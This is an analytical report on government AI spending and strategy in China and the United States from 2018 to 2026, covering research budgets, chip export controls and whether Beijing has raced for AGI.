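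Guidance funds, a type of state-backed venture capital fund, account for much of the confusion. A government body pledges a little of its own capital and asks state-owned companies and private investors for much more. According to *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET study (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), more than a thousand such funds existed by the end of 2018. They aimed to raise over $1.7 trillion in total but had commitments for only about $584 billion, roughly a third.

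Acharya and Arnold identified 48 funds that might have invested in AI, with fundraising targets totalling $628 billion. If these funds had raised a third of their targets, they held about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in 2018, as quickly as China's unusually fast chip fund, they paid out about $40 billion. And if they were twice as focused on AI as other state programmes, AI businesses received between $2 billion and $8 billion. Acharya and Arnold consider these assumptions very generous and add that companies would have spent only a fraction of the money on research. Fund managers often preferred safe investments such as established companies and industrial parks.

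Simply adding up the announcements gives $628 billion, but AI companies probably received about 1% of that or less in a year. Part of the gap arises because most funds spend their capital over as long as ten years.

### How much China spent on AI research in 2018

Acharya and Arnold estimated research spending separately. They started from the accounts of China's finance ministry, which show that central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) on science and technology in 2018. The accounts have no line for AI, so Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of two well-documented programmes and assumed that the same share held for similar spending.

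For basic research, the estimate was that AI received 1% to 3% of the natural science foundation's grant money. A search of grant titles and abstracts for terms such as "deep learning" found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1% of the money. Under the foundation's own categories, AI received 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included.

For applied research and development, they read 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 met a strict definition of AI, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks, and 85 met a looser one that included robotics and "smart" systems. After adjusting for the size of each programme, they estimated that AI received about 3% of the money under the strict definition and 10% under the looser one.

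Estimating military AI research spending required much more guesswork. The ministry's accounts leave 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. For their upper bound, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, which they thought highly unlikely. They then assumed that about 60% of it was research and that AI made up between 1% and 10% of that research.

Their ranges are $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian AI research and $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for military AI research, or $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion in total. They have very little confidence in the exact figures and ask readers to take only the order of magnitude from them. They are much more confident that the total is not tens of billions a year, because getting that figure from the public accounts would require far more extreme assumptions than theirs.

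In July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not specify that this was research or government spending, and nobody has published her method. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research, which made China appear to be outspending the United States many times over.

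Acharya and Arnold concluded that the two governments were spending sums of the same order of magnitude. They compared China's 2018 spending with American plans for fiscal year 2020, which included nearly $1 billion for civilian research and $4 billion for the Pentagon. The Pentagon figure is doubtful, because Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer, put defence investment in AI at nearly $1 billion in September 2019, whereas Petrella and colleagues put it at $7.4 billion. Adding the civilian money gives an American total of $2 billion to $8.4 billion, which matches the Chinese range. The comparison therefore can't show which government spent more, but it makes a huge Chinese lead in public research spending very hard to believe.

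A later CSET analysis of more than 18,300 public contracts suggests that China's military could be spending as much on AI as America's, or more, according to the South China Morning Post. This points to higher Chinese spending than the earlier estimate but is compatible with it, because the estimate's upper bound for Chinese military research already exceeded some estimates for the Pentagon. Contracts also cover equipment purchases, not only research.

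### The American AI Initiative

President Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019 with an executive order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order provided no new money, since only Congress can appropriate federal funds. A president can tell agencies to favour AI within their existing budgets, which is close to what China's State Council had told its ministries.

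The order did require agencies to count their civilian AI research in a standard way, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks, began to publish the totals. Federal Budget IQ (2019) reports the first of these, a request of $973.5 million for fiscal year 2020. NITRD had collected no such data for earlier years, so there is no good way to measure how much the initiative raised spending at the start. The United States had also been discussing its lead in AI without an official count of what its civilian agencies spent on AI research.

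The Trump administration requested $1.5 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2021. According to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, that was 54.3% more than it had requested for 2020 and 34.4% more than Congress had enacted for that year. Those percentages imply that Congress provided about $1.1 billion for 2020, about 15% more than the administration had requested. About $590 million of the 2021 request was for AI work within projects mainly about something else, such as robotics or data management.

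Congress also passed the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) sets out the Act's spending goals. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research in computing, was to get $868 million for AI in 2021 and $1.06 billion in 2025. The Department of Energy's share was to rise from $200 million to $262 million. Congress let NSF spend the full $868 million in the first year, twice what it had spent on AI in 2019. The Act's later increases were small, about 5% a year for NSF.

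### The commission's $32 billion

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, wanted far more. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. The central claim of its 750-page final report, published in March 2021, was that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" (quoted in Washington Times, 2021).

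*Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of NSCAI's report, recommended that the government double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. That would have brought AI funding close to that of biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health had $41 billion in 2020. According to Peterson, the commissioners also wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, and they wanted "perhaps $35 billion" for American chip factories. Schmidt and Work expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years.

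This was still modest compared with past crash programmes. Thirty-two billion dollars is about 0.1% of American GDP in 2026, the same level as Carter's energy research at its peak. Adding the $8 billion for defence, but not the chip factories, brings the total to $40 billion, less than a third of the Apollo level.

To reach $32 billion in 2026 by doubling every year, funding would have to be $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. The federal figures in the table come from NITRD, except the last, which comes from NITRD (2026).

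| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal AI research | Share of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | 78% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion (enacted) | 37% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (requested) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion (requested) | 9% |

The last two rows are presidents' requests, and Congress may have provided more or less. *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives $3.3 billion as the amount the government invested in 2025, but this appears to be the requested amount. The federal figures also include spending by some defence bodies, such as the Missile Defense Agency, so civilian spending was probably a little lower.

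Congress increased funding at first. Spending in 2023 was nearly three times the 2020 level and not far below what the commission had wanted, although part of the rise may reflect better counting. Spending then stopped growing, just when the commission had called for it to rise steeply.

It would be unfair to call this a broken promise. However sincere its members were, the commission could recommend $32 billion, or any other sum, without having to raise taxes or cut another programme. Congress is more fairly judged against its own law. Peterson found in early 2021 that Congress was already close to meeting that law's goals, though they were modest.

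The best argument for this restraint is that companies were funding AI themselves. CSIS puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, over three times what the commission wanted the government to spend in 2026. The commissioners had anticipated this argument and rejected it because they thought that companies were concentrating on machine learning at the expense of other approaches, that universities couldn't afford the computers they needed, and that the armed forces couldn't count on commercial products meeting their needs. These are reasonable grounds for public research, but they mostly concern what kind of AI the country gets and who can work on it, and they don't show that the United States would fall behind China without the public money.

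### The Brookings study of 34 plans

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), more than 30 countries and regions had published national AI strategies by the end of 2020, starting with Canada in 2017. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, read 34 plans totaling more than 1,700 pages and explain how they coded them in *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*.

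They first identified five goals: AI research, access to data, ethical algorithms, governance of AI, and the use of AI in public services. For each goal, they then asked whether the government meant to send the message in its plan, and whether other evidence about the country supported that message. The answers give four kinds of signal. A government might deliberately give a true figure for investment in medical AI, or it may reveal by accident that its infrastructure is poor by planning to spend heavily on it. It may also deceive on purpose, by promising better public services when it wants weapons, or give a false impression without meaning to.

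Governments' stated intentions matched conditions in their countries best on research and data, and worst on public services. Democracies openly promised to use AI for public services and authoritarian governments only hinted at it, but the researchers did not find enough supporting evidence in either group. They suspect that governments had other motives for adopting AI.

That last step is weak, because a government may sincerely want to try using AI in its hospitals even if the country is too poor or disorganised to have the conditions for it. The coding also sorts groups of countries by goal, so it can't show whether any one government meant what it wrote. The coding is most useful as a warning that a plan's stated purpose may not be its real one.

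Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence* found that most national AI plans contained little or nothing about who would do the work, by when, or how anyone would measure success, and it described the plans as "far more aspirational than practical".

They also criticised the plans for ignoring "funding realities". Most of this criticism concerns how AI would affect public revenue, not whether the plans had budgets. For example, self-driving cars would deprive local governments of income from speeding tickets. They also faulted governments for failing to plan for operational investments, and the sums they mention are small, such as the $125 million Canada had allotted.

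China's plan was more concrete than most, with dated targets, a responsible office and regular assessments. But it left much of the detail, including schedules for particular tasks, for officials to work out later.

### Which governments had passed a test by 2021

None of these governments came close to spending at the Apollo level of 0.4% of GDP. For China, that would have been about $56 billion in 2018, when its GDP was about $14 trillion. Acharya and Arnold's range for its AI spending is 4% to 15% of that amount. Adding their highest figure for guidance funds raises the upper end to about $16 billion, or 29%. For the United States, the Apollo level was about $85 billion in 2020, and the highest estimate of its AI research spending was a tenth of that. The spending of both governments fits the view that AI is one important technology among several.

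China has the best claim to have acted quickly. Its industry ministry produced a detailed action plan five months after the State Council's announcement, while Russia took 25 months to produce a strategy after Putin's remark. It is hard to say whether five months was fast by Chinese standards, and publishing a plan is easier than carrying one out. In the United States, NSF's AI spending doubled in two years, which is quick for a science agency. The wider effort was slower, and the commission took about as long to finish its report as the Manhattan Project took to build a working bomb after Roosevelt approved it.

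China's plan is evidence against the idea that its government thought AI decisive enough to sacrifice other goals for it. The plan invited foreign AI companies to open research centres in China and favoured open-source sharing, although it also called for civilian advances to reach the armed forces quickly. The United States made some sacrifices by restricting sales to Huawei in 2019, which cost American suppliers business. But that dispute was mainly about telephone networks, spying and sanctions, and broad controls on AI chips did not come until October 2022.

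American officials often talked about China, and Zhang and colleagues found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled from one Congress to the next. The budget changed much less. Anyone who believed both that AI was decisive and that China would soon be spending $70 billion a year on it should have found a civilian AI budget request of $1.5 billion absurdly small. Few officials acted as though they were losing a race that would decide who held power in the world. Perhaps they doubted the $70 billion figure or trusted American companies to stay ahead.

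Most of the other countries' plans contain too little detail to apply the tests. China's actions matched its claims most closely in these years, largely because its government had claimed less than Putin or the American commission did. It called AI a strategic technology and an engine of growth, and it roughly acted on that claim by spending a few billion dollars a year on research and pushing ministries and companies to adopt AI.

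## Chip export controls and federal AI spending in the United States, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment China would need to make its own. These restrictions forced companies to give up profitable business, which the research budgets and national plans of the previous five years had hardly done. The controls are therefore the best evidence from this period that a government might have meant what it said about AI.

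### What the 2022 rule covered

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. The bureau measured calculating speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip reaches that threshold if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The threshold for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes a second.

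Data exchange matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results. A games console has little use for such fast connections. The A100, a popular AI chip from the American company Nvidia, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so officials seem to have set both limits just low enough to cover it.

Taiwan makes most advanced chips, so the bureau extended the rule to chips made abroad with certain American software or technology. It also restricted a wider range of parts for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

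To keep China from making its own substitutes, the bureau restricted American goods bound for Chinese factories that produced advanced chips. For processors, that meant factories using manufacturing generations labelled 16 or 14 nanometres or below. For memory chips, it meant factories making flash memory with at least 128 layers or working memory at 18 nanometres or below. Americans needed a licence even to service foreign machines in these factories.

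The bureau told most applicants to expect a refusal. It predicted 1,700 more applications a year. For the factory equipment, it skipped the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

### What the 2023 revision closed

Nvidia soon produced the A800 for Chinese customers. This chip calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, which put it outside the rule. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the A100's successor. Chinese companies could therefore keep buying chips that were nearly as good for training AI.

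The Bureau of Industry and Security took about a year to respond. On 17 October 2023, it dropped the data-exchange condition (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023), which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around, as CSET points out. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq, the strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips with either a score of at least 4,800 or both a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

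| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| Invented small chip with a density of 6.5 | 2,000 | 300 | Allowed | Restricted |

The density limit stops a buyer from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Dropping the data-exchange condition would have been enough to restrict the A800 and H800, since both chips scored above 4,800, but Export Compliance Daily reports that officials credited the density limit.

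The revision also stopped companies headquartered in China from receiving the chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from cloud providers abroad. The bureau asked for comments on this practice but did not restrict it.

### How allies joined

ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the largest manufacturers of chip-making machines, so a Chinese factory that couldn't buy an American machine could often turn to a supplier outside the United States. Time called the October controls "fundamentally unilateral" and urged Washington to bring in other countries, as it had during the Cold War.

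The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in March 2023. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for nearly 90% of global sales of such equipment. The Dutch had been reluctant, and their trade minister said publicly that they would not simply copy the American measures. The United States also made some allowance for companies from allied countries by considering licences for their factories in China case by case, which mattered a great deal to the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

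The administration restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China before its allies did, so American firms risked losing sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors while China got the machines anyway. An ordinary trade official would probably have waited for the allies, but the administration evidently thought that delay was the bigger risk.

### What officials said they were doing

Three weeks before the controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in "foundational" technologies such as advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

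In the same speech he named three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade: computing (including AI, chips and quantum systems), biotechnology, and clean energy. At least in public, then, he treated AI as one important technology among several.

The bureau's stated reasons were mostly military. It said China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. The bureau also noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but did not mention AGI in its reasoning.

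Some officials took AGI seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Citing WIRED, it traces the key work to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and White House technology advisers Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. But it reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the month after the controls were introduced. Concern about AGI therefore explains the 2023 revision better than it explains the original rule.

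Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025 that AGI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility", though not a certainty, and that the government had to base its plans on that possibility. He wanted the United States to reach AGI first, because leading at the frontier would bring military, intelligence and economic power. Chips were an input that America partly controlled, so he saw no reason to hand them to a competitor. He also said that generative AI had changed the administration's thinking about which technologies to restrict.

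Sullivan was defending his own record by then, and hindsight may have made the policy sound more coherent than it was. Even so, he did not claim that AI would give one country permanent dominance. He expected no final state in which one side wins and the other loses, opposed trying to change China's government, and had helped start talks with Beijing on the risks of AI. His view is close to the claim that AI is strategically decisive but falls short of the strong form.

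### What the controls cost

Nvidia bore the most visible cost. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the quarter ending in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Nvidia had received no licences to ship restricted products to China. Nvidia (2024) reported data-centre revenue of $18.4 billion for that quarter. If China's share was 5%, sales elsewhere were about $17.5 billion. With those sales unchanged, raising China's share back to a quarter would have added roughly $5 billion.

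The true loss was probably much smaller, because many of the chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China would have gone to other customers. Demand exceeded supply, and Nvidia's chief executive said the company had to "allocate fairly" among customers. Its revenue for the year rose 126% to $60.9 billion. The decline in China followed the 2023 revision, so the original rule had cost Nvidia fairly little while its workaround lasted.

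Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that in the 20 days after new export controls, the share prices of affected American suppliers fell 2.5% more than market conditions would predict, a loss of $130 billion in market value. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the paper behind the estimate, also found lower profits, employment and bank lending at these firms, which struggled to replace their Chinese customers. The study covers controls on sales to selected Chinese firms, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of the 2022 rule alone, but it shows that officials had reason to expect controls of this kind to hurt American companies.

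China retaliated by restricting mineral exports. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military equipment, and it added some types of graphite that autumn. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the chip controls again, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces almost all the world's gallium, so these were credible threats even though the trade was small.

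The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023 even after China had retaliated, which is further evidence of American resolve. When the controls were introduced in October 2022, officials could only guess at their effects. A year later they had seen Nvidia's workaround, China's licensing requirements for mineral exports, and complaints from American firms. A government acting mainly for show could have left the loophole open and claimed success.

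The controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, which could leave American companies with fewer customers in the long run. But Chinese leaders had begun to treat chips as a matter of national security years earlier, after American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE. In CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a senior American official says that on a scale of one to ten, China's drive to remove foreign technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022. If he was right, the controls put fewer of those customers at risk than critics suppose.

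### A cheaper and broader explanation

Sceptics can point out that the controls cost the Treasury almost nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. That budget paid for enforcing controls on hundreds of categories of civilian technology with military uses, including chips. The Information found at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Congress could have doubled the bureau's budget for less than the value of two smuggling deals if officials believed that these chips would decide who led the world.

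The controls also served aims that had little to do with AGI. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, describes them as a reversal of more than 25 years of trade policy towards China. The older policy let China advance as long as it stayed behind, and restricted sales mainly to its military. The new policy covered the whole country and, in some cases, was meant to make Chinese technology worse. When Sullivan explained on the podcast why China was a special threat, he cited subsidised exports, malware in American infrastructure, the military build-up and Taiwan. Someone who thought AGI was unrealistic could have supported the controls for any of these reasons.

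The technical limits suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Weapons mostly run on older chips, so a government that only wanted to weaken China's armed forces would have had little reason to restrict chips by how fast they exchange data. That restriction makes sense if the aim was to stop China from training the largest AI models. CSET's statement that the 2023 revision reached beyond the chips needed to train frontier models supports this reading. The Wire China quotes Allen as saying that the aim was to limit China's future capacity, which also fits a concern about AI systems that didn't exist yet.

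The controls are therefore strong evidence that senior officials thought frontier AI would matter a great deal to military power, but weaker evidence that they thought it would be strategically decisive. Officials who were sure of that would probably not have left cloud access open, tolerated a known workaround for a year, or relied on a small, poorly funded agency to enforce the rules.

### Money for chip factories and money for AI

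President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, which Sullivan called "larger than the real cost of the Manhattan Project". That is true after adjusting for inflation, but the economy is now much larger. Spread evenly over five years, $52 billion is about 0.04% of GDP a year, or a tenth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

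Very little of the CHIPS Act money was for AI. About $39 billion was for factories and $11 billion for research on chips and chipmaking, with the rest for defence, training and work with allies. The factories would also make chips for cars, phones and fighter jets. A government could want these factories because it feared a war over Taiwan or because a chip shortage had stopped car production during the pandemic. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards for more than $30 billion, but companies received the money only as they met construction and production targets.

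Congress provided much less money than the science half of the Act authorised. Sullivan praised the Act for authorising the largest one-year percentage increase in basic research funding in 70 years, then added that "now we just need Congress to appropriate that funding." For 2024, the Act authorised nearly $16 billion for the National Science Foundation, and Congress provided about $9 billion, or 58%.

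Federal spending on AI research levelled off at about $3 billion a year after 2023. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is fast growth for a defence programme, but AI still made up only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's $842 billion request in 2024. The NSCAI had wanted $8 billion for defence AI research by 2025. The Pentagon's AI figures exclude secret programmes and probably some of the AI inside larger weapons projects, so actual military spending on AI may have been considerably higher.

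Civilian AI research and the Pentagon's AI request total about $4.8 billion for 2024, though some of that may be double-counted. This is about 4% of the $117 billion or so that the United States would have spent at the Apollo level of 0.4% of GDP. In the same years, the government was restricting one of the country's most successful export industries.

Sullivan said public money should "crowd in" private capital, not replace it. That did little for universities, which, as the NSCAI had argued, couldn't afford the computers they needed. Sullivan had mentioned a possible National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers across the country access to powerful computers. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a small pilot a year later, partly with donations from technology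 companies, but Congress had not funded the full program by the end of 2024.

### The Senate's $32 billion a year

In May 2024 four senators, led by the majority leader Chuck Schumer, published a plan for AI policy. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, a figure from the NSCAI's 2021 report. The plan had support from both parties, but it was not a bill. The senators asked committees to write the legislation and find the money.

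Congress never provided the proposed funding for civilian AI research. In March 2025 it mostly extended the previous year's budget, which left that research at about a tenth of the proposed amount. This was partly because a 2023 deal on the federal debt limited spending outside defence to about $700 billion in 2024. An extra $30 billion or so for AI would have required large cuts elsewhere or an exception to the limits. Congress made exceptions for disasters and the war in Ukraine in those years, so it could have made one for AI if enough members had thought it urgent. Sullivan said in 2025 that most members still lacked a "sense of urgency" about AI.

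### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would put them ahead of other orders. These measures would have been expensive, but the commission named no sum and could only advise.

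Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report. The report mentions AGI only a few times, always in the recommendations. It also refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a model. Its definition of AGI includes systems "as good as" people but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds, so it's unclear when such a project would have succeeded.

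These are serious faults in a document that proposes a national mobilisation. The missing evidence matters more than the technical slips, since a committee can get product names wrong and still be right about China. In the commission's defence, governments often have to act before they know what a rival is doing. Roosevelt, for example, could not have known that Germany was far behind on the atomic bomb. If AGI would give its first owner lasting power, even a modest chance of a secret Chinese programme could justify an expensive response. But this argument depends on AGI being decisive, which the commission also needed to show.

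The writer Gwern Branwen questioned that assumption in a comment that Obsolete reprinted. If the United States reached AGI a year or two ahead of China, Branwen argued, China would know that it was possible and rush to copy it. To turn a short lead into lasting power, the United States would have to use it to stop China, perhaps by sabotage or force, and Branwen doubted that advocates of a race had any such plan. If the lead would expire, the case for a crash programme is much weaker.

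Congress did not create the programme. Like the NSCAI, the commission did not have to fund what it recommended, so its recommendation is better evidence of how some advisers in Washington talked than of what the government believed.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. It ordered the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments to adopt AI faster, and told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI companies from spies. It also asked the government's AI Safety Institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. An accompanying framework barred agencies from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum treated AI as both a source of power and a danger. Like Trump's 2019 order, it provided no new money, and many of its deadlines fell after Biden left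 office in January 2025.

The institute and its British counterpart did test OpenAI's o1 model before its full release that December. Sullivan said in the summer of 2025 that the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum, but that the security agencies were still adopting AI too slowly. He blamed legal obstacles, classified computer systems and the government's habitual caution. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had heard that White House staff still had no chatbot at work, so some ran their queries at home and tried to remember the answers the next day. Sullivan agreed that this was a problem. He said he had become an avid user of such tools since leaving the White House, but had used them much less while he was in charge of the policy.

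## Whether China has raced for AGI, 2022–2026

The American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024 offered no evidence that China was racing to build it. China could have been racing anyway, since a government would have good reasons to hide such a programme and several Chinese AI companies openly wanted to build AGI. But Beijing gave an unusual sign of its priorities in 2026, when it kept out most of the hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips it could have imported.

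### What Xi Jinping has said

Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, seldom speaks about AI at length. Before 2026, he gave his fullest remarks at Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the party's top leaders, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary. The newsletter ChinaTalk called the April 2025 summary one of the "precious few utterances" on AI that come directly from him.

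That session, on 25 April 2025, was the Politburo's second on AI, after one in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. In the summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called AI a "strategic technology" that was leading a new industrial transformation. He wanted China to "win superiority" in AI and to master high-end chips and basic software so it could run its systems without foreign suppliers. He also wanted companies to lead innovation, told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and warned of unprecedented risks.

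In his published remarks, Xi comes closest to Putin's sentence about ruling the world when he uses the word "superiority," but that is a much weaker claim. A leader can want superiority in an industry such as electric cars without thinking that the winner will dominate everyone else.

His later remarks at home were similar. In his televised New Year's Eve address for 2026, he praised Chinese AI models and chip research, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 January he told officials at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), but he named quantum computing and biotechnology alongside it. TV Azteca's *Xi Jinping otorga gran importancia a la modernización científica y tecnológica* (2026) dates his visit to a technology park in Yizhuang,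 on the edge of Beijing, to 9 February. There he watched two robotic hands thread a needle. Folha de S.Paulo's *Xi Jinping coloca IA no centro da estratégia econômica da China* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article, reports that he has called AI the "lead goose" of the economy.

Xi sounds less competitive when he addresses foreigners. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025, he called AI "very important for shaping the future" and proposed a world organisation for it (*Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, 2025). His longest public speech on AI, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In it, he described AI as the next revolution after the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by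 a single country", that people must always control it, and that governments should work to "forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She isn't sure he means what Western safety researchers mean by it, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. He could plausibly mean political control. At a Politburo session on internet censorship in November 2025, Xi seemed to regard AI mainly as an aid to party control, according to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

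Xi kept to the same themes in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September he told Donald Trump at the White House that China and the United States compete in AI but have more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). On 18 November he told business leaders in Shenzhen, in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), that China was a testing ground for factory robots, farm robots and drone delivery. The next day, in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (2026), he asked the region's leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI".

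The speeches to foreign audiences deserve some suspicion, because a country under export controls gains if others see AI as something to share. But Xi's remarks to the Politburo, where he had less reason to win anyone over, also concern chips, industry and applications. Neither the 2025 summary nor the text of the Shanghai speech mentions AGI.

### What Americans say China wants

Much of the American belief that China is racing for AGI comes from other Americans. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it hadn't yet done so.

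Some Chinese officials do talk about rivalry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a new arena of strategic competition between great powers, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*. Chen runs an intelligence service, so we would expect him to notice rivalry, and in the same article he warned about cyberattacks and ideological manipulation. His phrase is better evidence of how Chinese security officials think than of what Xi believes, but it is a reason not to assume that the friendly speeches represent all Chinese opinion.

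### AI+ and the Five-Year Plan

China's main AI policy of 2025 was the AI+ initiative, a national blueprint for using AI in every industry. Its model was Internet+, a 2015 initiative to spread internet use. According to Transformer, the blueprint contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

The initiative's targets are for how widely AI is used. They are 70% "penetration" of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Ukrainian trade site ITnews in *Китай робить штучний інтелект абсолютним стратегічним пріоритетом* ("China makes AI an absolute strategic priority"). The targets may be easy to meet on paper, since a loose enough definition of penetration could count a firm where one employee uses a chatbot once a month. Still, a government mainly concerned with building AGI first would probably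 not have made the share of the economy using AI its main target.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. ITnews counts more than 50 mentions of AI in it, a record for any technology in a Chinese plan. One of them concerns AGI and states that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". "Explore" is a cautious verb that doesn't commit anyone to a method, a date or a budget. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses.

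In its earlier recommendations for the plan, the party's Central Committee listed the future industries it wanted to develop, and AGI was not among them. China Daily (2026) gives the list as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

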